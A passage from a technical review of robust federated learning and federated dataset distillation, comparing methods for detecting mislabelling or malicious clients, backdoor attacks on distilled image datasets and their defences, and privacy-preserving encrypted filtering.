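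The bound can also fail when some clients are malicious, because the server computes its percentiles from all clients' scores. If the 12 malicious clients land in the middle of the ranking, then at $\delta=0.60$ the server accepts only those 12 and rejects all 18 honest clients, a false-positive rate of 100%. A guarantee would need thresholds based on clients already known to be honest.

Alharbi and colleagues tested forged updates and backdoors, not label errors, and entropy is poorly suited to detecting some label errors. A prediction of 90% cat and 10% dog has the same entropy as one of 10% cat and 90% dog, so a client that consistently swaps the two labels could produce a model with an ordinary score. Scattered errors might be easier to detect, since they should make a model less certain.

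### Masked optimisation: correcting the labels of suspect clients

In *Robust Federated Learning against Noisy Clients via Masked Optimization*, Jiang, Wen and colleagues (2025) exclude no clients. All clients first train a shared model for 30 rounds, with a loss function that adjusts for each client's class proportions so that models trained on few examples of a class don't learn to ignore it. Each client then sends the server its average loss on every class. The server fits a mixture of two bell-shaped distributions to these lists of losses to divide the clients into a cleaner group and a noisier one.

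Clients in the cleaner group continue as before. In the noisier group, each example gets an adjustable label, a set of class probabilities that starts at the original label and changes during training. One term of the loss pulls the adjustable label towards the model's prediction, and another keeps it near the original. A third term rewards confident predictions, but only on the 80% of each batch with the lowest loss, because high-loss examples are more likely to be mislabelled. Finally, the client averages the adjusted label with the model's prediction to get a corrected label.

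The tests used 100 clients, ten per round, and a Dirichlet parameter of 0.5. With artificial noise, the error rate rose steadily from client to client, from zero to the maximum. The table gives the percentage accuracy on CIFAR-10, averaged over the classes. FedNoRo is an earlier method that divides clients in the same way and trains the noisier group more cautiously, but does not correct labels.

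| Wrong labels per client | Plain averaging | Median | Krum | FedNoRo | Masked optimisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–40%, symmetric | 63.0 | 63.7 | 36.3 | 70.8 | 71.3 |
| 0–80%, symmetric | 45.3 | 48.3 | 28.4 | 57.4 | 61.7 |
| 0–40%, asymmetric | 64.7 | 64.9 | 24.8 | 72.6 | 73.5 |
| About 40%, human | 73.4 | 71.8 | 36.8 | 81.3 | 81.4 |

FedNoRo already gave most of the gain over plain averaging. Correcting the labels made a clear difference only when some clients had up to 80% of their labels wrong. The median helped little, and did worse than plain averaging on human labelling errors.

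The server combines the clients' models with a geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all of them. It is unclear whether this helped. Jiang and colleagues report 72.4% accuracy with the geometric median and 71.7% with plain averaging. But they report an average recall (the share of each class that the model recognises, averaged over classes) of 71.3% with the geometric median, which would make plain averaging slightly better. The two measures should be identical because CIFAR-10's test set has equal numbers of each class, and they match in every other row of the comparison. A coordinate-wise median scored about six points lower than the geometric median.

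Jiang and colleagues give no detection rate or false-positive rate for clients. With error rates that rise gradually, no natural threshold separates clean clients from noisy ones. A false alarm does less harm here than under AntiFLipper, because the client keeps taking part, but its correct but unusual labels may still shift towards the shared model's predictions. Jiang and colleagues suggest that clients review the examples where the original and corrected labels disagree and relabel them by hand. A competent annotator would catch such cases.

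### Fed-RoSeC: a reliable core that relabels the rest

A third approach chooses a group of reliable clients and uses their model to correct the other clients' labels. Augello, De Paola and Lo Re designed it for phones that jointly learn to recognise malicious apps (*Federated Learning for Robust Malware Detection under Noisy Labels and Malicious Sybils*). Some owners label apps carelessly, and an attacker may create many false accounts ("Sybils") that swap the malware and harmless labels on every app.

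Their system, Fed-RoSeC, works as follows:

1. All clients train together for some rounds, and the server measures the distance between every pair of updates.
2. It sorts the distances into low, medium and high and groups clients with similar patterns. With 100 clients it forms ten groups.
3. It scores each group by its average distance from all other clients, then fits three bell curves to the scores, to separate honest, careless and malicious groups.
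4. The honest groups train a new model. Every other client computes that model's loss on its own examples and relabels those whose loss is very high.
5. Clients whose labels now look clean rejoin the training, and steps 4 and 5 repeat.
6. Clients that never improve replace all their labels with the model's predictions. Then everyone trains together.

Augello and colleagues set the threshold in step 4 for a false-positive rate of 5%, but their equation gives the loss at which an example has a 5% chance of belonging to the correctly labelled group. If the fitted curves are accurate, fewer than 5% of the relabelled examples should have had correct labels. This differs from the false-positive rate, which is the share of correct labels that the method changes.

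The Fed-RoSeC experiments used 78,137 Android apps, with those released before 2016 for training and later ones for testing. Fed-RoSeC and FedCorr, an earlier repair method that does not look for malicious clients, both worked when 20% of all labels were wrong. At 55%, Fed-RoSeC reduced the share of wrong labels to below 10%, but FedCorr increased it, because its model had learned from mostly wrong labels and changed correct ones to match. Fed-RoSeC still brought the share below 10% when about three quarters of the labels were wrong.

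That last result is consistent with the earlier argument that no aggregation rule can cope when most labels are swapped, because Fed-RoSeC also assumes that honest clients' updates vary more than those of an attacker's false accounts. It uses the shape of the distribution of distances to decide whether the high or low scores belong to honest clients. If it chooses wrongly, the attackers' model relabels the honest clients' data. Honest clients had the higher scores in about 71% of the experiments, but a version that always assumed this did worst of those tested.

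Hospitals fit this assumption less well than false phone accounts do. If most hospitals in a group used the same faulty labelling software, their data and updates would still vary, and nothing would mark them as the bad group.

The paper charts the make-up of some groups but gives no overall rate of honest clients treated as suspect. The repair step may also work against its own purpose. If a phone owner correctly labels a kind of malware that the shared model has not seen, the example has a very high loss, so the method may relabel it as harmless.

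### A client with 20% wrong labels

A client with 20% wrong labels still has 80% correct ones. Whether to exclude it depends mainly on what the other clients hold.

Suppose first that the client is one of 20 similar clients with 500 examples each, and that the other 19 have labelled everything correctly. Suppose also that repair would fix 80% of the client's wrong labels and wrongly change 5% of its correct ones.

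| Treatment | Examples in the joint data | Wrong labels | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the client alone | 10,000 | 100 | 1.0% |
| Exclude it | 9,500 | 0 | 0% |
| Repair its labels | 10,000 | 40 | 0.4% |

Excluding the client loses 400 of the 9,900 correct labels, or 4%, which does little harm because the other clients have similar examples. Leaving the client alone also does little harm, so the choice between the two matters little. The client has four times as many correct labels as wrong ones, so repair reduces the number of wrong labels as long as it spoils correct labels at less than a quarter of the rate at which it fixes wrong ones.

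Now suppose the client is the only one with images of a certain disease. It holds 500 images with that label, of which 400 show the disease. If the server excludes the client, the joint dataset contains no examples of the disease. With ten equally common classes, a model trained on it can't exceed 90% accuracy. If the server keeps the client's data unchanged, distribution matching places the synthetic images 20% of the way towards what the 100 mislabelled images show, which is bad but much better than having no examples of the disease.

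Repair with a shared model doesn't help here either. Fed-RoSeC would train its reference model without the suspect client, so the training data would contain no examples of the disease. The 400 correct images would then have a high loss, and Fed-RoSeC would give many of them wrong labels. The client would have to clean its own data, by hand or with one of the single-machine methods.

AntiFLipper's experiments show how bad a client's labels have to be before excluding that client helps. In each case, eight of the 20 clients flipped some of their labels, and AntiFLipper excluded all eight.

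| Labels flipped by the eight clients | Plain averaging | Excluding all eight |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 73.6% | 72.1% |
| 50% | 71.9% | 71.3% |
| 100% | 44.2% | 72.0% |

When the eight clients flipped a quarter or half of their labels, excluding them slightly reduced accuracy overall. Rahman and colleagues attribute this to the loss of correctly labelled data. The test probably understates the harm of careless labelling, because the clients flipped a new random subset in every round. Over several rounds, the model was therefore also trained on most examples with their correct labels. An annotator's mistakes stay the same in every round, so a network can memorise them.

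Excluding a client lowers accuracy more on real hospital data. Malkani (2026), in *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?*, trained models on medical datasets that keep their natural division between hospitals. For every attack by a hospital, Malkani also trained a model without that hospital, to separate the damage done by the attack from the loss of honest data. On heart-disease records from four hospitals, leaving out the largest, which held 41% of the records, lowered accuracy by 15 to 19 percentage points. Under rules that count every hospital equally, the attack itself changed accuracy by at most 2.6 points more. On skin images from six centres, leaving out the largest lowered accuracy by 7.5 to 10.4 points, and the attack itself lowered it by 2.3 to 3.8.

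So even a perfect detector leaves a large loss when the bad client holds much of the data. If the labels are wrong by mistake, asking the hospital to correct them could recover most of that loss.

### Which honest clients lose out

*Attack of the Tails* (2020) tested whether Krum and Multi-Krum exclude honest clients with rare examples. An attacker held pictures of Southwest Airlines planes labelled "truck", and ten honest clients held pictures of the same airline's planes correctly labelled "airplane". The rest of the data was CIFAR-10, which has no such planes. Krum never selected any of the honest clients. Multi-Krum selected them occasionally, but only when several took part in the same round and so supported one another.

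In a second test, one honest client among 90 had 588 extra pictures of another airline's planes, all correctly labelled. Krum kept out the attacker's backdoor but also rejected this client, and the final model recognised those planes poorly. Without a defence, the model learned both the planes and the backdoor.

Malkani found that the clients with the least typical updates suffer most, and these are not always the smallest. On the heart data, the median and similar rules gave the least influence to the smallest hospital, which had 6% of the records. On the skin images and a set of breast-cancer records, they tended to discount the larger institutions, with correlations between size and influence from −0.35 to −0.77. Weighting hospitals by size can make the problem worse. One skin clinic holds 53% of the images, so a weighted median returns that clinic's update and ignores the other five.

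False alarms can be most common when no client is malicious. Dou and colleagues, whose SafeFL judges clients on a distilled dataset made by the server, also tested FLAME with 100 clients on CIFAR-10. With no attackers, FLAME rejected 43% of the honest clients. When 30 clients sent backdoor updates, it rejected about 20% of the honest ones. Their table gives 7% as the false-positive rate for this test and 20% as the share of attackers missed, but the two columns seem to be swapped, because only the reverse order matches the overall detection accuracy of 84% in the same table.

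Dou and colleagues reject clients for one round at a time, partly because permanent removal could exclude some honest clients. This helps a client that has one unusual batch, but not one whose data is always unusual.

Uneven data doesn't always make detection harder. *TinyGuard* (2026) reports that about 80% of the clients it flagged were malicious, both at a Dirichlet parameter of 0.5 and at the more uneven setting of 0.1. If it caught all ten malicious clients in a group of 50, it would also have flagged two or three honest ones. However, the attackers reversed the sign of their whole update, which is much easier to detect than a set of mislabelled images.

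A false alarm can harm the client as well as reduce accuracy. *Fairness in Federated Learning* (2025) lists damage to the client's reputation, exclusion from later projects and lost payments, and argues that developers should weigh these harms against the risk of missing an attacker. In a group of a few hospitals, where everyone knows who has left, the damage to reputation may be the most serious.

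Having few clients is itself a problem for these methods. The four detectors above were designed around tests with 20 to 100 clients (30 for SD-CSFL), whereas medical collaborations usually have three to six members. The server would learn very little from fitting a mixture of two bell curves to four hospitals. Krum needs at least five clients to withstand one bad one, and with four clients the trimmed mean is the same as the median.

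### What distillation would change

A server that collects gradients for distillation should screen each class separately. AntiFLipper adds up a client's results over all classes, which can hide an error in one of them. Suppose the network is 80% accurate on every class, and a client holds ten classes in equal amounts. Half of the images the client labels "cat" show dogs, which the network classifies as cats 5% of the time. The network's measured accuracy on the client's "cat" images is then 42.5%, a drop of 37.5 points, but its accuracy over all the client's images drops by less than four points. The reports already contain the counts for each class, so the server would need no new information.

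Smaller groups of examples give noisier results. For an honest client with 20 cats, chance alone moves the reported accuracy by about nine points (one standard deviation), so a gap of 37.5 points would be clear. With five cats, the standard deviation is 18 points, and the same gap could be due to chance. Checking each class separately also creates more opportunities for error. Twenty clients and ten classes make 200 comparisons, so a test with a 1% false-positive rate would flag two honest contributions per round on average. The server should therefore collect evidence over many rounds, as AntiFLipper does with its trust scores.

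The server should also apply exclusion to each class separately. In the earlier example of ten clients, it would then lose the three mislabellers' real cat images but none of their dog images.

This does not help when only one client holds a class. The expected accuracy $\hat A_k$ for that class is then the client's own accuracy, so its residual for the class is always zero. This protects an honest client from exclusion, but it also hides wrong labels. The server could at least list the classes that depend on a single client so that someone can check a sample by hand.

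The hardest change is dealing with the effect that bad labels have already had on the synthetic images. AntiFLipper took an average of 15 rounds to exclude clients that flipped all their labels and 39 rounds to exclude those that flipped a quarter. With very uneven data, it took about 70 rounds. In distillation by gradient upload, the synthetic cat images would have been moving towards a target that included dogs during those rounds. Further rounds with a clean target may undo this, but no one seems to have measured how completely.

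Even if the server saves every client's gradients, it cannot simply recompute the images without the bad client's gradients if the network trains on the synthetic images between rounds. Removing those gradients changes the images, which changes the network's weights, so the honest clients' saved gradients no longer match the network. Going back to an earlier version of the images does not usually help either, because a client with bad labels has usually had them from the first round.

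Because the server matches each class separately, it could restart only the affected class and ask the remaining clients for new gradients. It could also screen clients before distillation, using Jiang and colleagues' 30 rounds of ordinary training, and start the synthetic images only after dealing with the suspect clients. Pooling avoids most of the difficulty, because the server can delete the client's images. If it has already trained a shared network on them, as in FedDM, it must retrain that network too.

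## Secure Federated Data Distillation: hidden triggers and the conflict between privacy and inspection

A server has to see what each client sends in order to screen it, but clients have good reason to hide their contributions, because a contribution can reveal the private data it was made from. Secure Federated Data Distillation (SFDD), the set-averaging system described earlier, lets clients disguise what they send. It was also tested with clients that plant a hidden trigger.

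### Five clients compared with one machine

In Secure Federated Data Distillation (SFDD), clients adjust a shared set of synthetic images and the server averages their versions. Each client uses its own randomly initialised network, which it trains on the synthetic images between rounds.

*Secure Federated Dataset Distillation* (Arazzi, Cihangiroglu and colleagues, 2025) compares SFDD, with the data spread evenly over five clients, with Zhao and colleagues' gradient matching on one machine. The table gives test accuracy in per cent with 50 images per class.

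| Dataset | One machine | SFDD |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 98.3 | 98.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | 53.1 | 53.4 |
| SVHN (photographed house numbers) | 81.7 | 81.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | 29.7 | 29.4 |
| GTSRB (German traffic signs, 43 classes) | 75.6 | 71.1 |

Only GTSRB shows a clear loss. Scarce data probably doesn't explain it, because each client had about 124 traffic signs per class. CIFAR-100 clients had only 100 images per class, yet the loss on that dataset was just 0.3 points. In a separate test with 10 images per class, increasing the number of clients from five to 10 or 15 made little difference.

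It makes sense that averaging works well here. If all clients used the same network, measured the mismatch as a squared distance and took one step, the average of their adjusted images would equal the images one machine would get by stepping towards the average gradient. SFDD only approximates this because the clients' networks differ. Bad contributions are averaged in the same way, so with $z$ clients, each client's changes have weight $1/z$.

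### Doorping with up to 40% of clients hostile

*Backdoor Attacks Against Dataset Distillation* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced Doorping, an attack for someone who controls the whole distillation, such as a company that distils its customers' data. A simpler attack adds a fixed pattern, the trigger, and a false label to some original images before distillation. It works only in some cases, probably because compression removes the trigger, much as it removes scattered label errors. Doorping keeps adjusting the trigger during distillation so that it survives. Models trained on the distilled data assigned the attacker's label to nearly every image containing the trigger, and none of the nine defences tested was effective.

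In SFDD, an attacker controls only some of the clients. Arazzi and colleagues tested groups of 3, 5 and 10 clients, with up to $(z-1)/2$ of the $z$ clients hostile. The maximum was therefore one of three, two of five and presumably four of ten, since the formula gives 4.5. With three clients, the attack succeeded almost 100% of the time. Its success generally fell as the group grew, most clearly on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB with ten clients. The results for five and ten clients appear only in a chart.

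The preprint by Arazzi and colleagues did not explain this decline. The journal version attributes it to dilution, saying that a single client or small group has less influence on a larger average. But the share of hostile clients rose from 33% to 40%, and their influence on an average depends on that share.

Dilution could still be the reason if each hostile client used its own trigger. Each trigger would then have a weight of 33% in the group of three, which had one hostile client, 20% in the group of five, which had two, and 10% in the group of ten, which had four. If all hostile clients used the same trigger, its weight would be 40% in both larger groups. Arazzi and colleagues don't say which they tested. Another possible reason is that dividing a fixed dataset among more clients leaves each attacker with less data for fitting its trigger. Repeating the ten-client test with one shared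 trigger would help to settle the matter. Until then, it would be risky to rely only on having many clients for protection.

One hostile client in a group of three was enough for the attack to succeed. Arazzi and colleagues argue that groups of three are rare in federated learning, which typically involves tens or hundreds of clients. But one of their own examples is hospitals that share medical data, and a group of hospitals can be small. Malkani's heart-disease records came from only four.

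SFDD does not detect or exclude any clients. Arazzi and colleagues name the trimmed mean and Krum as possible defences but leave adapting them to images for future work. A pixel-wise trimmed mean is possible, but to withstand four hostile clients out of ten it would have to drop the four highest and four lowest values of each pixel and average the remaining two, which is the median. Honest clients' versions also differ because each client uses its own network, and those differences might hide a trigger.

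Arazzi and colleagues did not test plain mislabelling or uneven data. Their backdoor results are a poor guide to mislabelling, because a careless annotator doesn't optimise anything the way a backdoor attacker does. If 30% of clients confuse cats with dogs, the average should move towards the wrong images by about the same amount whether there are ten clients or a hundred.

### Why accuracy doesn't reveal a trigger

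Ordinary test images don't contain the trigger, so researchers report both a backdoored model's accuracy on clean images and its attack success rate, which is the share of triggered images that receive the attacker's label. Yang, Lv and colleagues, in *SNEAKDOOR* (2025), backdoored a CIFAR-10 set distilled by distribution matching. Models trained on it had a clean accuracy of 62.6% and an attack success rate of 98.9%.

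Some attacks do lower clean accuracy. Yang, Yan and colleagues, in *Poisoned Distillation* (2026), study an attacker who alters a finished distilled dataset. The attack reduced accuracy from 42.6% to 35.9% on a CIFAR-10 set made by gradient matching with ten images per class. Someone with a clean copy would notice the difference, but a user who receives only the altered set has nothing to compare it with.

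### Filtering the originals before distillation

*RDM-DC* (Zheng and Li, 2023), an early defence, tried to keep poisoned images from influencing the distilled dataset. Zheng and Li used distribution matching on a single machine and poisoned 1% of CIFAR-10. The attack was meant to make trained models misclassify one chosen image, which would change accuracy on a test set of 10,000 images by only 0.01 percentage points.

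For each batch, the defence finds the direction $v$ in which the images' features $r_i$ vary most. It then gives each image the score

$$s_i=|\langle r_i-\bar r,\;v\rangle|,$$

where $\bar r$ is the average feature vector. It drops the images with the highest scores and averages the rest. If the poisoned images lie far enough from the others, they cause much of the variation along $v$ and so receive high scores. Zheng and Li compared this with simpler rules, over five target images and five runs for each:

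| Rule for averaging the features | Accuracy | Successful attacks in 25 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 59.3% | 15 |
| Median | 44.1% | 15 |
| Trimmed mean | 51.1% | 15 |
| Dropping the images farthest from the average | 57.0% | 11 |
| RDM-DC | 57.7% | 0 |

RDM-DC stopped the attack and lowered accuracy by 1.6 points, while the median lowered it by 15 points without stopping the attack. One likely reason is that the features of single images are skewed, with many values at or near zero, so the median is a poor substitute for the mean. DistDD's median may have less of this problem because it compares clients' gradients, each already averaged over a batch.

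The method needs an estimate of the poisoned share $\varepsilon$ and drops $3\varepsilon$ of the images. If all the poisoned images carry the same label, $\varepsilon$ is their share of that class. On CIFAR-10, 1% of the whole dataset is 500 images, or 10% of one class, so the method would drop 30% of the class. At least 1,000 of the 1,500 dropped images would be honest ones, those with the most extreme features, perhaps including the hairless cats. Zheng and Li report only overall accuracy, which would hardly reflect such a loss.

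RDM-DC also needs the features of every original. Zheng and Li envisage a trusted body, such as a hospital or government agency, collecting and distilling the raw data. In joint distillation, only the client could run the filter, and a malicious client would skip it. Zheng and Li suggest that their analysis extends to gradients, so a server could try to filter whole clients in the same way. But if three of ten clients were bad, dropping a fraction $3\varepsilon$ would remove nine of the ten.

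### Looking for triggers in the synthetic images

A distilled CIFAR-10 set with ten images per class contains 100 images, few enough for a person to check. Liu and colleagues expect such a check to catch crude triggers pasted onto finished images, but more recent attacks are harder to see.

SneakDoor, the attack introduced in *SNEAKDOOR*, fits a faint trigger to each picture instead of using one fixed pattern. The scenario resembles pooling in that one party distils its own data and passes the result to another, which trusts it. The attack escaped several automatic detectors. Two other defences often weakened the backdoor, but usually with a large loss of accuracy. On CIFAR-10, one of them cut the attack success rate from 98.9% to 13.8% and accuracy from 62.6% to 13.9%, close to guessing. The same defence did better on STL-10, another set of photographs, where it reduced attack success from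 97% to 4% and accuracy from 59.8% to 47.2%.

The attacker does not have to be a client. In *Poisoned Distillation*, which first appeared in 2025 as *Dark Distillation*, the attacker intercepts and alters the finished set on its way to users. The attack does not need the original images, and in the quickest tests it took less than a minute on one graphics card. In most tests, nearly all images containing the trigger then received the attacker's label. The paper argues that users would struggle to notice the changes because distilled images already look abstract. This is plausible, but the paper supports it with five pairs of example images rather than a test on people.

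A digital signature from the server would expose this kind of tampering, since any change made after signing would invalidate it. It would not help against a malicious client, because the server would be signing a set that already contained the backdoor.

### How privacy measures can hide bad labels

A curious server in SFDD can also threaten clients' privacy by searching for a batch of images that would account for the changes a client made to the synthetic set. Arazzi and colleagues tried this on unprotected clients and recovered recognisable images.

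As a countermeasure, clients blur their own labels. A client replaces the label "cat" with a mixture that gives weight $1-\epsilon$ to cat and $\epsilon/(k-1)$ to each of $k-1$ other classes, drawn at random. With $k=3$ and $\epsilon=0.2$, the label might be 80% cat, 10% truck and 10% frog. The client doesn't send the server the classes it drew, so the server can't retrace the calculation. On CIFAR-10, blurring raised the mean squared error of the server's reconstructions from 0.80 to 2.42. This is evidence that blurring hinders one type of attack, but it doesn't formally guarantee privacy.

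The blurring changed accuracy by at most 1.1 points compared with distillation on one machine, although larger values of $k$ lowered accuracy further. The small loss makes sense because the client uses the same blurred label for its real and synthetic images, so synthetic images of cats are still matched to real ones. A wrong label does more harm because it puts images of dogs into the batch of cats.

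A detector, however, might mistake the blur for label noise. The usual classification loss is linear in the label, so the gradient on a batch of cats becomes

$$0.8\,g_{\text{cat}}+0.1\,g_{\text{truck}}+0.1\,g_{\text{frog}},$$

where $g_j$ is the gradient the client would get if it labelled the whole batch $j$. On average, a client would get the same result by labelling 10% of its cats "truck" and another 10% "frog". In a gradient-sharing system, the server would receive this mixture directly. In SFDD it sees only the adjusted images, so the resemblance is less direct. But honest clients draw different random classes, which should make their contributions differ more from one another. That gives a mislabeller more room to hide and makes false positives more likely. How large these effects are is unknown, because Arazzi and colleagues did not run a detector.

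Wang and Wang tried a more conventional protection for DistDD. Each client clips each example's gradient to a length of at most $C$, sums the gradients over the batch, adds random noise with standard deviation $\sigma C$ to each coordinate, and divides by the batch size. They varied $\sigma$ from 0.01 to 100, and accuracy dropped markedly once $\sigma$ exceeded 0.01. Formal privacy guarantees of practical strength usually need a $\sigma$ of around 1, which is 100 times larger.

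Noise of that size would also remove much of the median's protection. In a network with 320,000 weights, trained on batches of 256 examples, the average gradient has length at most $C$, so a typical coordinate is at most $C/\sqrt{320{,}000}$, or about $0.0018\,C$. At $\sigma=1$, the noise in each coordinate is $C/256$, or about $0.0039\,C$. When the noise is larger than the gap between honest and mislabelled values, mislabellers shift the median about as much as the mean, as with the noise that Chen and colleagues add on purpose. At $\sigma=0.01$, the noise is small enough for the median to work normally but gives the clients very little privacy.

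A detector that combines evidence from many coordinates and rounds could work better, because independent noise partly cancels out. This kind of noise hides single examples, so a client with thousands of wrong labels may still be detectable.

Secure aggregation limits the server more severely. Clients add random masks to their contributions, and the masks cancel when the server adds everything up, so the server can recover only the total. In the earlier example, seven careful clients and three mislabellers sent ten numbers that add up to 5.5, the same total as if all ten had sent 0.55. The server can compute the mean from that total, but not the median, and it can't identify which client is suspect.

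Arazzi and colleagues plan to extend SFDD with both encryption and a filter for malicious contributions. Encryption would rule out the filter unless the filter can work on encrypted data.

### Filtering encrypted contributions

Filtering under encryption is possible, and its overhead is falling. The systems below are for federated training, but they work on lists of numbers, so they could in principle handle per-class gradients or SFDD's pixels.

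*PRoVeFL* (Kasyap, Pradhan and colleagues, 2026) splits the work between two or more servers. It uses homomorphic encryption, which allows arithmetic on numbers without decrypting them. The clients' updates are all multiplied by the same secret random number. The servers compute the differences between encrypted updates and jointly decrypt only these scaled differences. Scaling doesn't change their order, so the servers can still sort and compare them. The updates stay private as long as at least one server is honest, and each server can check the others' calculations.

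The amount of data traffic depends heavily on the aggregation rule. The table shows it in gigabytes for two servers and a model with 100,000 weights.

| Rule | 10 clients | 100 clients |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on the length of each update | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| FLTrust | 0.026 | 0.263 |
| Trimmed mean | 0.061 | 2.257 |
| Krum | 0.110 | 13.030 |

Krum compares every pair of clients, so its traffic grows steeply with the number of clients. PRoVeFL is much faster than earlier systems, at least for simple rules. With 200 clients, 500,000 weights and a simple limit on the size of each coordinate, each server needed 3.5 seconds, compared with 31 for ELSA and 458 for Prio. In the robustness tests, accuracy fell slightly from about 90% when 40% of the clients were malicious. Those clients forged updates or planted backdoors. Kasyap and colleagues did not test label flipping.

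Distillation would multiply this traffic. With ten classes and 320,000 weights, a DistDD client uploads 3.2 million numbers per round, 32 times as many as in the table. If traffic grows in proportion, a trimmed mean over ten clients would need about 2 gigabytes per round and roughly 1,000 gigabytes over DistDD's 500 rounds. That would be a heavy load for a few hospitals, but not an impossible one. SFDD would need only about 0.19 gigabytes per round, because ten CIFAR-10 images per class contain 307,200 pixel values.

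Encryption can also affect which aggregation rule a server uses. *Practical Framework for Privacy-Preserving and Byzantine-robust Federated Learning* (2025) notes that earlier private systems filtered whole updates by their distances and avoided the median and trimmed mean. Distances need only addition and multiplication, but a median needs many comparisons, which take more resources under encryption. PRoVeFL largely avoids this problem by comparing the scaled differences after decryption, and in its tests the trimmed mean needed less traffic than Krum.

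Encrypting less also reduces computation and communication. In *Efficient Byzantine-Robust Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning via Dimension Compression* (2025), the server uses homomorphic encryption only for the filtering step, while random masks, which need less computation, protect the rest. This cut computation more than 500-fold and communication sixfold compared with an earlier system, ShieldFL. Compressing the updates before filtering cut computation by a further factor of 25 to 35 and communication by a further factor of 17. The defence still worked when updates were compressed to a ten-thousandth of their original size, which is 32 numbers for a network with 320,000 weights. A forged update may still be detectable in so few numbers, but the effect of a few mislabelled images might not be.

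Encrypted filters mostly measure how far a client is from the others, and distance alone can't distinguish dogs mislabelled as cats from rare cats. The comparison suggested earlier, between a client's "cat" gradient and the other clients' "dog" gradients, might also be possible under encryption, because the group's combined "dog" gradient doesn't need to be secret. PRoVeFL already makes this kind of comparison for FLTrust, which has the lowest overhead of any rule in the table apart from the length limit. A client whose "cat" gradient is very similar to the combined "dog" gradient could then check its labels without showing them to anyone.
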